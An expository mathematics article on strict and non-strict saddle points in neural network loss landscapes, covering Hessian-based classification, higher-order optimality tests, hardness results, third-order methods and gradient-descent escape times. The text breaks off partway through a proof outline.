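# Strict and Non-Strict Saddle Points in Neural Network Loss Landscapes, and Why Gradient Methods Stall at Them

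## What is a saddle point, and when is it strict?

A saddle point of a function is a point where the slope is zero in every direction, but some nearby points are higher and others are lower. The name comes from the riding saddle, which curves up towards the horse's head and tail and down on either side. Saddle points matter in machine learning because training a neural network means taking small steps downhill on a function of many variables, and the steps shrink as the slope does. How long training stays near a saddle depends a good deal on whether the saddle is strict, meaning that the surface curves downward in at least one direction. At a non-strict saddle there is no such direction, and the way down can be found only from finer features of the surface than its curvature.

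### The loss and its derivatives

A neural network computes an output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Write w for the vector of all n weights. The loss L(w) is a single number that measures how badly the network with weights w does on its training data; a common choice is the sum of the squared differences between its outputs and the correct ones. The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of the n first derivatives of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent therefore steps the other way, over and over:

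w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

The small positive number η is the step size. In practice, engineers usually estimate the gradient at each step from a small random sample of training examples, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent. Theorists often let η shrink towards zero, and the sequence of steps then approaches a smooth curve, called gradient flow, that solves dw/dt = −∇L(w).

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which ∇L(w) = 0. Gradient descent that starts exactly at a critical point never moves, because the update there is zero. Some critical points are the good solutions that training is meant to reach, and others are places where the loss could still fall a long way. The gradient cannot be used to tell them apart, since it is zero at all of them.

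The next thing to examine is the Hessian, the n-by-n matrix of second derivatives. It is symmetric, so it has n real eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, with eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Near a critical point w\*, a small displacement with components c₁, …, cₙ along those eigenvectors changes the loss by approximately

½ (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λₙcₙ²)

Each eigenvalue λ is thus the curvature of the loss along one principal direction. Moving a small distance t either way along the corresponding eigenvector changes the loss by about ½λt², so the loss rises if λ is positive and falls if λ is negative. If λ is zero, this approximation gives no change, and any actual change depends on the terms of order t³ and higher.

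The definitions that Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2022), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, set out are the standard ones:

- A **local minimum** is a point with a neighbourhood in which no point has a lower loss. A local maximum is the same with "higher".
- A **saddle point** is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum.
- A saddle point is **strict** if its Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue.
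- A saddle point is **non-strict** if its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

The eigenvalues of the Hessian often determine the type of a critical point. If all of them are positive, the point is a local minimum, and if some are positive and some negative, it is a strict saddle. Ge, Huang and colleagues noted in *Escaping From Saddle Points* (2015) that the eigenvalues are not enough to classify the point when none is negative and at least one is zero. Such a point may be a local minimum or a saddle.

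### Two saddles at the origin

The usual textbook example of a strict saddle is x² − y², which Jain and Kar (2017) plot and analyse in *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning*. Its gradient is (2x, −2y), which vanishes only at the origin. Its Hessian is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and −2. (The caption to their plot misprints both entries as −2.) From the origin, the function rises both ways along the x-axis and falls both ways along the y-axis, the direction with eigenvalue −2.

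The function y² + x³ has a non-strict saddle at the origin. Its gradient, (3x², 2y), is zero only there. The Hessian is diagonal with entries 6x and 2, so its eigenvalues at the origin are 0 and 2, and neither is negative. The origin is still not a minimum, because at (−t, 0) the function equals −t³, which is below zero for every positive t, however small. It is not a maximum either, because at (t, 0) the function equals t³.

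Near the origin, x² − y² is much steeper than y² + x³ along the best escape path. At a distance of 0.1 along that path, x² − y² has fallen by 0.01 and its gradient has length 0.2, while y² + x³ has fallen by 0.001 and its gradient has length 0.03. At a distance of 0.01, the gradients have lengths 0.02 and 0.0003. The descent order k is the power of the distance at which the loss falls along the best escape path, so it is 2 for x² − y² and 3 for y² + x³. Since each step of gradient descent is proportional to the gradient, a higher order means far smaller steps at the same short distance from the saddle.

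The Hessian alone cannot identify a non-strict saddle. At the origin, y² + x⁴ has zero gradient and a Hessian with diagonal entries 0 and 2, the same as for y² + x³, which has a non-strict saddle there. But y² + x⁴ is never negative, so the origin is a minimum. Distinguishing the two functions by their derivatives at that point requires third or higher derivatives.

### Degenerate is a wider word than non-strict

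A critical point is degenerate if its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2026) remark in *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up* that every non-strict saddle is degenerate. The Hessian at a non-strict saddle has no negative eigenvalue, and if all its eigenvalues were positive the point would be a local minimum, so at least one must be zero. The converse is false because strict saddles and minima can also have zero eigenvalues.

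| Function | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Degenerate? | What the origin is |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2, 2 | no | local minimum |
| x² − y² | 2, −2 | no | strict saddle |
| x² − y² + z³ | 2, −2, 0 | yes | strict saddle |
| y² + x³ | 2, 0 | yes | non-strict saddle |
| x³ − 3xy² | 0, 0 | yes | non-strict saddle |
| y² + x⁴ | 2, 0 | yes | local minimum |

Degenerate minima often come in connected families. For example, the function (x² + y² − 1)² reaches its minimum of zero at every point on the unit circle, and its curvature along the circle is zero. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, liken this shape to the bottom of a wine bottle. The Hessians of neural networks typically have many eigenvalues at or near zero, which makes degenerate critical points common. Non-strict saddles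 need not be common, however, because the zeros may belong to flat minima or to saddles that also have a negative eigenvalue.

Papers use these terms differently. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, use "non-degenerate" as a synonym for "strict", so the third function in the table would have a non-degenerate saddle in their sense and a degenerate one in the sense above. They also count local maxima as saddle points, which they admit is an abuse of nomenclature. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017), in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*, likewise include local maximisers among the strict saddles. This does not weaken their theorems, which require a direction of negative curvature but no direction in which the function increases. From here on, "saddle" excludes local maxima. The choice makes no difference for deep linear networks,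 which have no activation functions, because their squared loss has no local maxima under weak assumptions on the data.

### The strict saddle property, with constants

A function has the strict saddle property if each of its critical points is either a local minimum or a strict saddle. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) uses this yes-or-no definition, and *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness* (2026) still does. The definition is enough for theorems about where gradient descent ends up, but too weak for theorems about how long it takes to get there, because a saddle whose only negative eigenvalue is −0.000001 counts as strict even though the function barely curves downward there.

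Ge and colleagues therefore put numbers into the definition. A function is (α, γ, ε, δ)-strict saddle, for four positive constants, if at least one of these statements holds at every point w, critical or not:

- The gradient at w has length at least ε.
- The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at w is −γ or lower.
- The point w lies within a distance δ of some local minimum, and within 2δ of that minimum every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least α.

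So wherever the gradient is small, either the surface curves clearly downward in some direction or a well-shaped minimum is nearby. For example, the function ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y² has a saddle at the origin, with eigenvalues 1 and −1, and two minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its Hessian is diagonal with entries 1 and 3y² − 1. Wherever y lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the second entry is −0.25 or lower. Within 0.2 of either minimum, both entries are at least 0.92. At every point outside that band and more than 0.1 from both minima, the gradient has length at least 0.1. The function therefore has the property with α = 0.92, γ = 0.25, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1.

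A function with even one non-strict saddle fails the property for every choice of constants. The gradient and the smallest eigenvalue are both zero at such a point, so it fails the conditions on slope and negative curvature. The point also cannot lie in the required region around a minimum, because every eigenvalue there is at least α. The same argument excludes any function with a degenerate minimum, which seems too restrictive because a flat valley of equally good solutions does not obstruct training.

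Jin and colleagues use a looser version for this reason. They keep the conditions on the gradient and on negative curvature but require only that the remaining points lie close to the set of local minima, whatever its shape. Their example is factoring a symmetric matrix M of rank r as UUᵀ, with the loss ½‖UUᵀ − M‖². Multiplying a solution U by any r-by-r rotation gives another solution, so for r ≥ 2 the solutions form a continuous family along which the curvature is zero. This loss therefore satisfies the looser definition but not the 2015 one. The guaranteed negative curvature is σ/3 and the gradient threshold is σ^(3/2)/24, where σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of M. Both go to zero with σ, so the property holds for every such M, but the guarantees are very weak when σ is tiny.

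### Approximate second-order stationary points

An algorithm that runs for finitely many steps will almost never land exactly on a critical point, so theorists define a target with some tolerance. A second-order stationary point has zero gradient and no negative eigenvalue. Jin and colleagues call w an ε-second-order stationary point if

‖∇L(w)‖ ≤ ε and λ_min ≥ −√(ρε)

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at w. The constant ρ bounds how fast the Hessian can change from place to place: between two points a distance r apart, it changes by at most ρr. The square root looks odd but has a simple origin. Over a distance r a curvature can build up to ρr and a gradient to roughly ρr². Setting r = √(ε/ρ) turns these into √(ρε) and ε, so the two tolerances correspond to one and the same distance. Some authors prefer to leave them separate, and *Escaping Saddle Points via Curvature-Calibrated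 Perturbations* (2025) begins from a definition with one tolerance for the gradient and another for the curvature.

*Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) points out that if every saddle of a function is strict, its exact second-order stationary points are precisely its local minima. The definition is useful because of this equivalence, which does not hold when a function has non-strict saddles. A non-strict saddle has zero gradient and a Hessian whose smallest eigenvalue is zero, so it meets both conditions for second-order stationarity exactly, however small ε is.

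For y² + x³, the constant ρ is 6. With ε = 0.01, the conditions require a gradient no longer than 0.01 and a smallest eigenvalue no lower than about −0.245. Every point on the x-axis between about −0.041 and 0.058 satisfies both, including points with negative x, where the function is already below its value at the saddle. For x² − y², the smallest eigenvalue is −2 everywhere, so no point satisfies the conditions under any curvature tolerance below 2. Most escape guarantees prove that an algorithm quickly reaches an approximate second-order stationary point. Such a proof does not establish whether the algorithm has stopped at a minimum or at a non-strict saddle.

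### Why attention moved from minima to saddles

Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that saddles were a greater obstacle to training than local minima with high loss, which researchers had long considered the main problem. They began with random functions of many variables. A critical point of such a function is a minimum only if the surface curves upward in all n directions. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, the chance would be 2 to the power −n, which is below one in 10²⁹ for a hundred variables. The eigenvalues are not independent, but physicists had shown more carefully that in random Gaussian functions, critical points with higher loss have a larger share of negative eigenvalues, and those far above the global minimum are overwhelmingly likely to be saddles.

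To see whether networks behave the same way, they trained small ones on shrunken images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. They then searched for critical points with Newton's method, which uses the Hessian to solve for a zero of the gradient. The share of negative eigenvalues did rise with the loss. They also found a large cluster of eigenvalues near zero, which they read as a sign of plateaus around the critical points.

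This measurement is weaker than it looked. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) showed that Newton-type searches can settle where the gradient is not zero but points along directions in which the Hessian is zero. On a linear network, where the true critical points are known, a strict enough cut-off on the gradient recovered the right relation between loss and negative curvature. With a nonlinear activation in the same network, the search no longer behaved as if it were converging to critical points. The points it reached still showed a relation much like the one from 2014, so the earlier searches may not have found critical points either. The paper also cites theoretical work showing that bad local minima do exist in almost all network losses.

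The random-function argument can explain why saddles should be common, but it cannot explain non-strict ones. A random Gaussian function has an eigenvalue of exactly zero at a critical point with probability zero, so its saddles are all strict, and Lee and colleagues note in the 2016 paper that such functions have the strict saddle property. Non-strict saddles need structure that random functions lack but is plentiful in networks. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, study tree tensor networks, a family of models that extends deep linear networks to nonlinear functions. They proved that, for any target the model can represent, every local minimum with the smallest possible weight norm is a global minimum. Yet the family includes targets that gradient descent cannot learn in a practical number of steps, such as the parity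 of a set of input bits (whether the number of ones is odd). They identify saddles of high descent order as the likely cause.

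## How can higher derivatives show a way down that the Hessian misses?

The functions y² + x³, y² + x⁴ and y² − x⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 0 and 2, but the second has a minimum there and the other two have saddles. They differ along the x-axis, the direction of zero curvature at the origin, where they reduce to x³, x⁴ and −x⁴.

### The term that decides

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a polynomial whose coefficients come from the derivatives at that point. For a small displacement s from a critical point w\*, the expansion to fourth order is

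L(w\* + s) ≈ L(w\*) + (1/2) H[s, s] + (1/6) T[s, s, s] + (1/24) F[s, s, s, s]

The linear term vanishes because the gradient is zero. H is the Hessian, and H[s, s] is the sum of Hᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs of weights. T is the array of third derivatives, with one entry for each triple of weights, and F is the corresponding array of fourth derivatives.

Along a straight line from w\*, s equals tu, where u is a direction of length one and t is the distance. The expansion then becomes a polynomial in t with t², t³ and t⁴ terms. Close to w\*, the lowest power with a non-zero coefficient outweighs the rest. For example, at t = 0.01, t² is a hundred times t³. So if the curvature along u is not zero, its sign determines whether the loss rises or falls. If the curvature is zero, the cubic term determines this, and the quartic term matters only if the cubic term is also zero.

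A cubic term changes sign with t. If its coefficient is not zero, the loss falls on one side of w\* and rises on the other, so w\* cannot be a minimum, whatever the higher derivatives are. A quartic term has the same sign on both sides, so it can make the loss rise both ways, as x⁴ does, or fall both ways, as −x⁴ does.

*Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (Anandkumar and Ge, 2016) classifies critical points by how fast the loss can fall away from them. It calls w\* a p-th-order local minimum if the loss near w\* falls below L(w\*) by at most a constant times the distance from w\* raised to the power p + 1. Despite the name, such a point need not be a minimum. A saddle of descent order k is a local minimum of order k − 1, but not of order k. For example, a strict saddle is a first-order local minimum, and y² + x³ has a second-order one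 at the origin.

### The third-order condition

The same paper gives a test for third-order local minima. A point w\* passes if

- the gradient at w\* is zero;
- the Hessian at w\* has no negative eigenvalue;
- T[u, u, u] = 0 for every direction u in the null space of the Hessian, that is, every direction with Hu = 0.

When no eigenvalue is negative, the null space contains exactly the directions of zero curvature, so the last condition rules out the one-sided descent described above. Anandkumar and Ge prove that a point passes the test exactly when it is a third-order local minimum, provided that the third derivatives change at a bounded rate. A computer can run the test in polynomial time by computing the null space, restricting T to it, and checking whether every entry of the restricted array is zero.

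The function y² + x³ fails the test at the origin because its third derivative along the x-axis is 6. Both y² + x⁴ and y² − x⁴ pass because that derivative is zero there, so the test does not distinguish the minimum of the first function from the saddle of the second.

The monkey saddle, x³ − 3xy², fails as well. The entries of its Hessian are 6x, −6x and −6y, so the matrix vanishes at the origin and every direction lies in the null space. In polar coordinates the function is r³ cos 3θ. Three valleys leave the origin, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, with ridges between them. The saddle gets its name because a monkey sitting on it would need two of these valleys for its legs and one for its tail. Along each valley floor the function equals −r³, so the descent order is 3.

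Exactly half of all directions from the origin lead down the monkey saddle. This holds for any cubic form that is not zero everywhere, because reversing a direction reverses the form's sign. Finding a way down is therefore easy where the curvature is zero, although the descent along a randomly chosen direction may be slight.

### A way down that bends

The function x²y + y² passes the third-order test at the origin but still has a saddle there. Its gradient, (2xy, x² + 2y), vanishes only at the origin, where the Hessian is again diagonal with entries 0 and 2. The null space is the x-axis. The function is zero everywhere on that axis, so its third derivative along it is also zero.

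No other straight line leads down at first. Along the line through the origin in the direction (a, b), the function is b²t² + a²bt³, and for b ≠ 0 the positive t² term is larger in size than the t³ term when t is small. But the rise can be very short. The function turns negative once x exceeds 0.1 on the line y = −0.1x, and once x exceeds 0.01 on the line y = −0.01x. A path that flattens out towards the origin can stay in the negative region all the way in.

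Completing the square gives the best such path:

x²y + y² = (y + x²/2)² − x⁴/4

For a given x, the function is lowest at y = −x²/2, where it equals −x⁴/4. At x = 0.1, this path has moved sideways by 0.005 and the function has fallen by 0.000025. In the coordinate Y = y + x²/2, the function is Y² − x⁴/4. Since Y² is never negative, the function can't fall by more than x⁴/4 along any path, so the descent order is 4. Apart from the factor of a quarter, the function is the saddle y² − x⁴ with its valley bent into a parabola.

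The descent comes from combining two terms. Suppose the curvature in some direction is α > 0, so moving a distance v in that direction contributes ½αv² to the loss. Suppose the third derivatives also contribute a mixed term −βu²v, where u is the distance moved along a flat direction. For a given u, the sum of these terms is smallest at v = βu²/α, where it equals −β²u⁴/(2α). With α = 2 and β = 1 this is −u⁴/4, as above (the sign of v only determines which way the parabola bends). The two terms cannot produce a decrease larger than fourth order in u, which is the main reason the third-order test is exact.

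Checking a function only along straight lines can miss a way down. Joseph Serret's 1886 calculus textbook gave a criterion for maxima and minima that amounted to this check, and Giuseppe Peano found a counterexample. With its sign flipped, Peano's surface is (y − x²)(y − 2x²). It rises at first along every line through the origin, but along the parabola y = 1.5x² it equals −x⁴/4, so it falls.

For cubic polynomials, a stronger test detects curved paths down. In *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*, Ahmadi and Zhang (2020) replace the last condition with the requirement that the gradient of the polynomial's cubic part vanish throughout the Hessian's null space. For x²y + y², the cubic part x²y has gradient (2xy, x²). At (1, 0), which lies in the null space at the origin, this gradient is (0, 1), so the origin correctly fails the test. They prove that a point of a cubic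 polynomial is a local minimum if and only if it passes, and that whenever a point with zero gradient and no negative curvature fails, some parabola leads down from it.

The test is no longer reliable once quartic terms are present. Adding cx⁴ to x²y + y² gives (y + x²/2)² + (c − ¼)x⁴, which has a minimum at the origin if c is at least ¼ and a saddle if c is smaller. The first three derivatives at the origin are the same for every c. Ahmadi and Zhang give the example 2x⁴ + 2x²y + y², which has a minimum at the origin that their test for cubics would reject.

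So from fourth order on, a correct test has to combine several derivatives. Cartis, Gould and Toint (2017), in *Optimality of orders one to three and beyond*, derive such conditions by following curved paths of the form w\* + ts₁ + t²s₂ + …, where s₁ is the initial direction and s₂ sets the bend. At a point that passes the third-order test, with s₁ in the null space, the coefficient of t⁴ is

(1/2) H[s₂, s₂] + (1/2) T[s₁, s₁, s₂] + (1/24) F[s₁, s₁, s₁, s₁]

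and it must not be negative for any choice of s₁ and s₂. For x²y + y², with s₁ = (1, 0) and s₂ = (0, b), it equals b² + b, which reaches −¼ at b = −½. With two variables this is a school exercise. In general, Cartis and colleagues find the conditions beyond third order very hard to interpret or check.

### An algorithm that uses the third derivative

Anandkumar and Ge's algorithm alternates between two kinds of step. One is a cubic-regularised Newton step, which Yurii Nesterov and Boris Polyak introduced in 2006. Ordinary Newton's method replaces the loss by its second-order Taylor expansion and jumps to the critical point of that expansion, which may be a saddle. Nesterov and Polyak add a penalty on long steps and choose the displacement s that minimises

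∇L(w) · s + (1/2) H[s, s] + (ρ/6) ‖s‖³

where ρ is again the bound on how fast the Hessian changes. With the penalty, the model never lies below the true loss, so any step that lowers the model lowers the loss at least as much. The model need not be convex (bowl-shaped), but Nesterov and Polyak showed how to minimise it in polynomial time.

Their guarantee uses a single number μ, the larger of √(‖∇L‖/ρ) and −2λ_min/(3ρ) at the point where the step ends. Each step lowers the loss by at least ρμ³/12. If the loss can fall by at most Δ in total, at least one of the first t steps lowers it by no more than Δ/t, so μ at the end of that step is at most (12Δ/(ρt))^(1/3). At the point with the smallest μ so far, the gradient therefore shrinks at least as fast as t^(−2/3), and any negative curvature at least as fast as t^(−1/3).

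At a non-strict saddle, μ is zero and the method stops. For y² + x³, with ρ = 6, the model at the origin is y² + ‖s‖³, which has its minimum at s = 0. The function equals −t³ at distance t from the origin along the negative x-axis, but the model misses this descent because its penalty adds t³ in every direction.

Anandkumar and Ge therefore add a step based on the third derivative. Write M for a bound on how fast the third derivatives change, and Q for a number discussed below. One round of the algorithm goes as follows:

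1. Take a cubic-regularised Newton step, and call the new point z.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of the Hessian at z and sort them by eigenvalue, lowest first. The first one, the first two, the first three and so on span n nested subspaces. In each, compute the size C of the third derivative, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Keep the largest subspace whose highest eigenvalue is at most C²/(12MQ²).
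3. If C is too small compared with the gradient left at z, start the next round. Otherwise draw random directions u from the subspace until T[u, u, u] is at least C/Q in absolute value.
4. Move a distance C/(MQ) along u or −u, whichever makes the cubic term negative.

Anandkumar and Ge call the subspace in the second step "competitive" because the third derivative there can outweigh the curvature. Using only the exact null space would not work, because it can be empty of directions even close to a saddle. At (0.01, 0), near the saddle of y² + x³, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0.06 and 2, so its null space contains only the zero vector, although the way down through the origin is very near.

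The search uses random directions because finding the direction with the largest cubic term is NP-hard in general. (A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, which most computer scientists do not believe is possible.) Random directions work because a cubic polynomial of Gaussian variables is rarely close to zero, and two draws suffice on average. The drawback is the factor Q, a constant times n^1.5. The n^1.5 arises because a Gaussian vector in n dimensions has length about √n, and scaling it to length one divides the cubic term by the cube of that length.

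With the numbers in the recipe, the gradient, the remaining curvature and the fourth-order error can each cancel at most a quarter of the gain from the cubic term. At least a quarter of the gain remains, so the loss falls by at least C⁴/(24M³Q⁴).

If the set of points with loss no higher than at the start is closed and bounded, every limit point of the algorithm passes the third-order test. Anandkumar and Ge also bound how fast μ and C fall. Their bound on the number of rounds needed to bring C below a fixed threshold grows like Q^4.5, or about n^6.75. For a thousand weights, that factor is above 10²⁰. This is an upper limit from a proof that wasn't optimized for its dependence on n, and actual runs might need far fewer rounds. The amount of computation in each round is harder to dismiss, because the array T has n³ entries, a trillion for a network of only 10,000 weights. Automatic differentiation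 can compute T[u, u, u] quickly for one chosen u, but the search for the subspace needs much more than that.

Because the method relies on third derivatives, it can leave a genuine minimum. For example, x² − 100x³ + x⁴ has a minimum at zero, but its cubic term is so large that the algorithm can jump away and find the far lower minimum near x = 75. For the same reason, the method is not guaranteed to leave the origin of x²y + y², which satisfies every condition that the theorem guarantees at a limit point.

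### Why fourth order is out of reach in general

Anandkumar and Ge prove that finding a fourth-order local minimum is NP-hard. This holds even for smooth functions that have their global minimum within distance one of the origin and increase along every ray beyond that distance.

The proof starts from a quartic form q, a polynomial in which every term has degree four, such as x⁴ − 3x²y² + y⁴. Deciding whether such a form is ever negative is NP-hard. The eigenvalues of a matrix give the answer for a quadratic form, but quartic forms have no equivalent test. The problem is hard even for quartic forms of the type Σ Aᵢⱼxᵢ²xⱼ². Such a form is never negative exactly when zᵀAz ≥ 0 for every vector z without negative entries, and A can be chosen so that this condition encodes whether a graph has k vertices with no edges between them.

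Now consider the function g(x) = q(x) + ‖x‖⁶. At the origin its first three derivatives all vanish, so the origin passes the third-order test whatever q is. There are two cases:

- If q is never negative, g increases along every ray from the origin. The origin is then the only critical point, and any algorithm that finds a fourth-order local minimum must return it.
- If q is negative in some direction, g falls like the fourth power of the distance in that direction, so the origin is not a fourth-order local minimum. Any other point x that the algorithm returns is critical along its own ray, which requires 4q(x) + 6‖x‖⁶ = 0 and hence q(x) < 0.

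The output therefore shows whether q is ever negative, so a fast algorithm for finding fourth-order local minima would also solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

Half of all directions descend on a cubic form, but on a quartic form the descending directions can be a tiny fraction of the whole. Finding one is hard only when that fraction is extremely small. If at least one direction in a thousand descended, a few thousand random guesses would almost always find one.

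Ahmadi and Zhang worked out how the difficulty depends on the degree of a polynomial, completing a 1987 result by Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi on recognising minima of quartics:

| Question | Degree 3 | Degree 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Is a given point a local minimum? | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Does the polynomial have a local minimum? | semidefinite programs | NP-hard |
| Does it have a point with zero gradient and no negative curvature? | semidefinite program | NP-hard |
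| Does it have a critical point? | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A semidefinite program is an optimisation problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. Under mild conditions, standard methods solve it to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. A local minimum of a cubic polynomial is easier to find than a critical point, even though every local minimum is a critical point.

These theorems concern the worst case over all polynomials of a given degree. Lee and colleagues cite the hardness of finding descent directions at degenerate critical points as a reason why some assumption like the strict saddle property is unavoidable in general. But the loss of a particular network is a single, highly structured function, and many directions may lead down from its saddles, or a way down may even be known in advance. For example, the loss ½(1 − abcd)², with weights a, b, c and d, has a saddle at the origin.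 Its leading nonconstant term there is −abcd, a quartic form that is negative in half of all directions, so the hardness theorem has no bearing on finding a way down from that saddle.

NP-hardness is not unique to saddles either. *On Approximate Computation of Critical Points* (Ahmadi and Hall, 2026) shows that even finding a point with a small gradient is intractable for some cubic polynomials. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a point where the gradient is smaller than the largest coefficient times n^(½−η), for any fixed η > 0, even if an exact critical point exists whose coordinates are all −1, 0 or 1. The well-known guarantee that gradient descent reaches small gradients assumes a loss that is bounded below and a gradient that changes at a bounded rate, and these cubics have neither property. Whether a hardness theorem matters for training depends on whether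 training losses resemble the hard instances, which the theorem does not establish. Networks can represent some hard problems, as the parity targets studied by Furman and colleagues show.

### What newer higher-order methods cost

Since 2016, research on third derivatives has mostly aimed at reaching critical points in fewer steps. Gradient descent needs about ε^(−2) gradient evaluations to reduce the gradient to length ε, according to the overview in *Faster Newton Methods for Convex and Nonconvex Optimization in Gradient Complexity* (2025). Cubic regularisation needs about ε^(−3/2) steps, each using a Hessian, and third-order methods need about ε^(−4/3) steps. At ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, that is a million gradient evaluations for gradient descent, 32,000 steps for cubic regularisation and 10,000 steps for third-order methods.

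Such counts leave out the work inside each step, where a third-order method must minimise a polynomial of degree three or four in n variables. For convex functions, Nesterov showed that a strong enough penalty makes this polynomial convex too. This made such methods, known as *tensor methods*, practical to implement, according to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of his work. Convex functions have no saddles, however. For non-convex functions, *Global Optimality Characterizations and Algorithms for Minimizing Quartically-Regularized Third-Order Taylor Polynomials* (Cartis and Zhu, 2025) still describes efficient minimisation of these polynomials as an open question. Cartis and Zhu's own method replaces the polynomial with a sequence of simpler ones that have diagonal cubic terms.

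Another line of work uses the tractable column of the table. *Third-Order Newton Methods with Semidefinite Programming* (Silina and Zhang, 2022) presents a method that steps to a local minimum of the cubic Taylor expansion, found by solving a semidefinite program. Far from a minimum of the loss, the expansion may have no local minimum, so the step does not exist. *A Globally Convergent Third-Order Newton Method via Unified Semidefinite Programming Subproblems* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a quadratic penalty when needed to fix this. On five two-variable test problems, with 4,500 starting points in all, the method met the stopping criterion in 99.91% of runs, against 55.42% for the version without a penalty. It still ran more slowly than a second-order method. The number of unknowns in each semidefinite program grows like n², reaching about half a million for a thousand weights. The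 proof guarantees only a small gradient, after up to about ε^(−2) evaluations, the same exponent as for gradient descent.

Ahmadi, Chaudhry and Zhang (2023), in *Higher-Order Newton Methods with Polynomial Work per Iteration*, use derivatives of any fixed order d by solving two semidefinite programs per step. The size of these programs grows polynomially with the number of variables n, in line with the Taylor expansion, which has on the order of n^d terms. Close to a minimum, the error after each step is at most a constant times the d-th power of the previous error. The proof requires every eigenvalue of the Hessian at the minimum to be positive, which excludes the flat valleys common in networks. Ter Voert and de Klerk (2026), in *Further analysis and extension of the higher-order Newton method*, report that a later variant also converges on non-convex functions, but only to a critical point,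 which may be a saddle of any kind.

Of the recent proposals, the method in *Proximal Point Newton Methods for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) needs the least computation. It uses only gradients and Hessians but matches the ε^(−4/3) rate of third-order methods, up to logarithmic factors. One version uses Hessian-vector products to avoid storing the Hessian, and needs about ε^(−5/3) of them to reach a gradient of length ε. The method's speed depends on the third derivative being smooth, but it is designed to find only an approximate second-order stationary point, which can be a non-strict saddle.

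## Why does gradient descent slow down near a strict saddle and still get away?

Gradient descent takes small steps near a saddle because the gradient there is small. At a strict saddle, each step along a direction of negative curvature leads to a point where the gradient is slightly larger, so the next step is longer. The distance from the saddle therefore grows exponentially, hardly changing for a long time and then increasing very fast.

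### The escape time on a quadratic

The function (x² − λy²)/2 is the simplest case. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −λ, where λ is positive, and its gradient is (x, −λy). One step of gradient descent therefore multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 + ηλ. With η below 1, x shrinks towards zero while y grows. From a start at y = δ, gradient descent is at y = (1 + ηλ)^t δ after t steps, so it reaches y = 1 after

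t = ln(1/δ) / ln(1 + ηλ) ≈ ln(1/δ) / (ηλ)

steps. The approximation is good when ηλ is small. For a step size of 0.1, the exact formula, rounded up, gives these escape times:

| Initial offset δ | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 49 | 463 | 4,608 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 97 | 926 | 9,215 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 194 | 1,852 | 18,430 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 387 | 3,703 | 36,860 |

Shrinking the starting offset from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ only doubles the escape time, because escape time depends on the logarithm of the offset. Curvature matters much more, since a saddle that is ten times flatter takes about ten times as long to leave. At a strict saddle with λ = 0.000001, escape from an offset of 0.01 takes 46 million steps.

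A plot of the loss would look flat for most of the run and then drop. With λ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, y reaches 0.1 only at step 170 of 194. By then the y term has lowered the function by just 1% as much as it will have at y = 1.

The number of weights has little effect on how long escape takes. In n dimensions, a random point at distance one from the saddle has an offset of about 1/√n along any given direction. For a billion weights that is about 0.00003, and with λ = 1 and η = 0.1, gradient descent escapes in about 109 steps.

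Lee and colleagues note that gradient descent on a general quadratic with Hessian H resembles power iteration, which finds a matrix's dominant eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. Here the matrix is I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix. Each step multiplies the component along the i-th eigenvector by 1 − ηλᵢ, so when the step size η is small, the component along the direction of most negative curvature eventually dominates.

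### Why almost no starting point leads into a strict saddle

In the quadratic example, gradient descent converges to the saddle only if it starts with y exactly zero. These starting points form a line, which has no area, so a starting point drawn at random from the plane misses it with probability one. In 2016, Lee and colleagues proved that, for smooth functions in general, the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to a strict saddle has measure zero, meaning zero volume.

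The bad set is harder to describe when the function is not quadratic. For ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², a gradient step of size η replaces y by y(1 + η − ηy²). Every start on the x-axis converges to the saddle at the origin. Lee and colleagues, who use this function as an illustration, give the x-axis as the whole bad set, but the set also includes lines further out. With η = 0.1, starts with y = ±√11, about ±3.32, land on the x-axis after one step, and starts with y at about ±4.32 land there after two. These lines also have zero area, but a proof has to account for such pieces.

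Lee and colleagues do so in five steps:

1. Treat one update as a map g(w) = w − η∇L(w). The critical points of the loss are exactly the points that g leaves in place.
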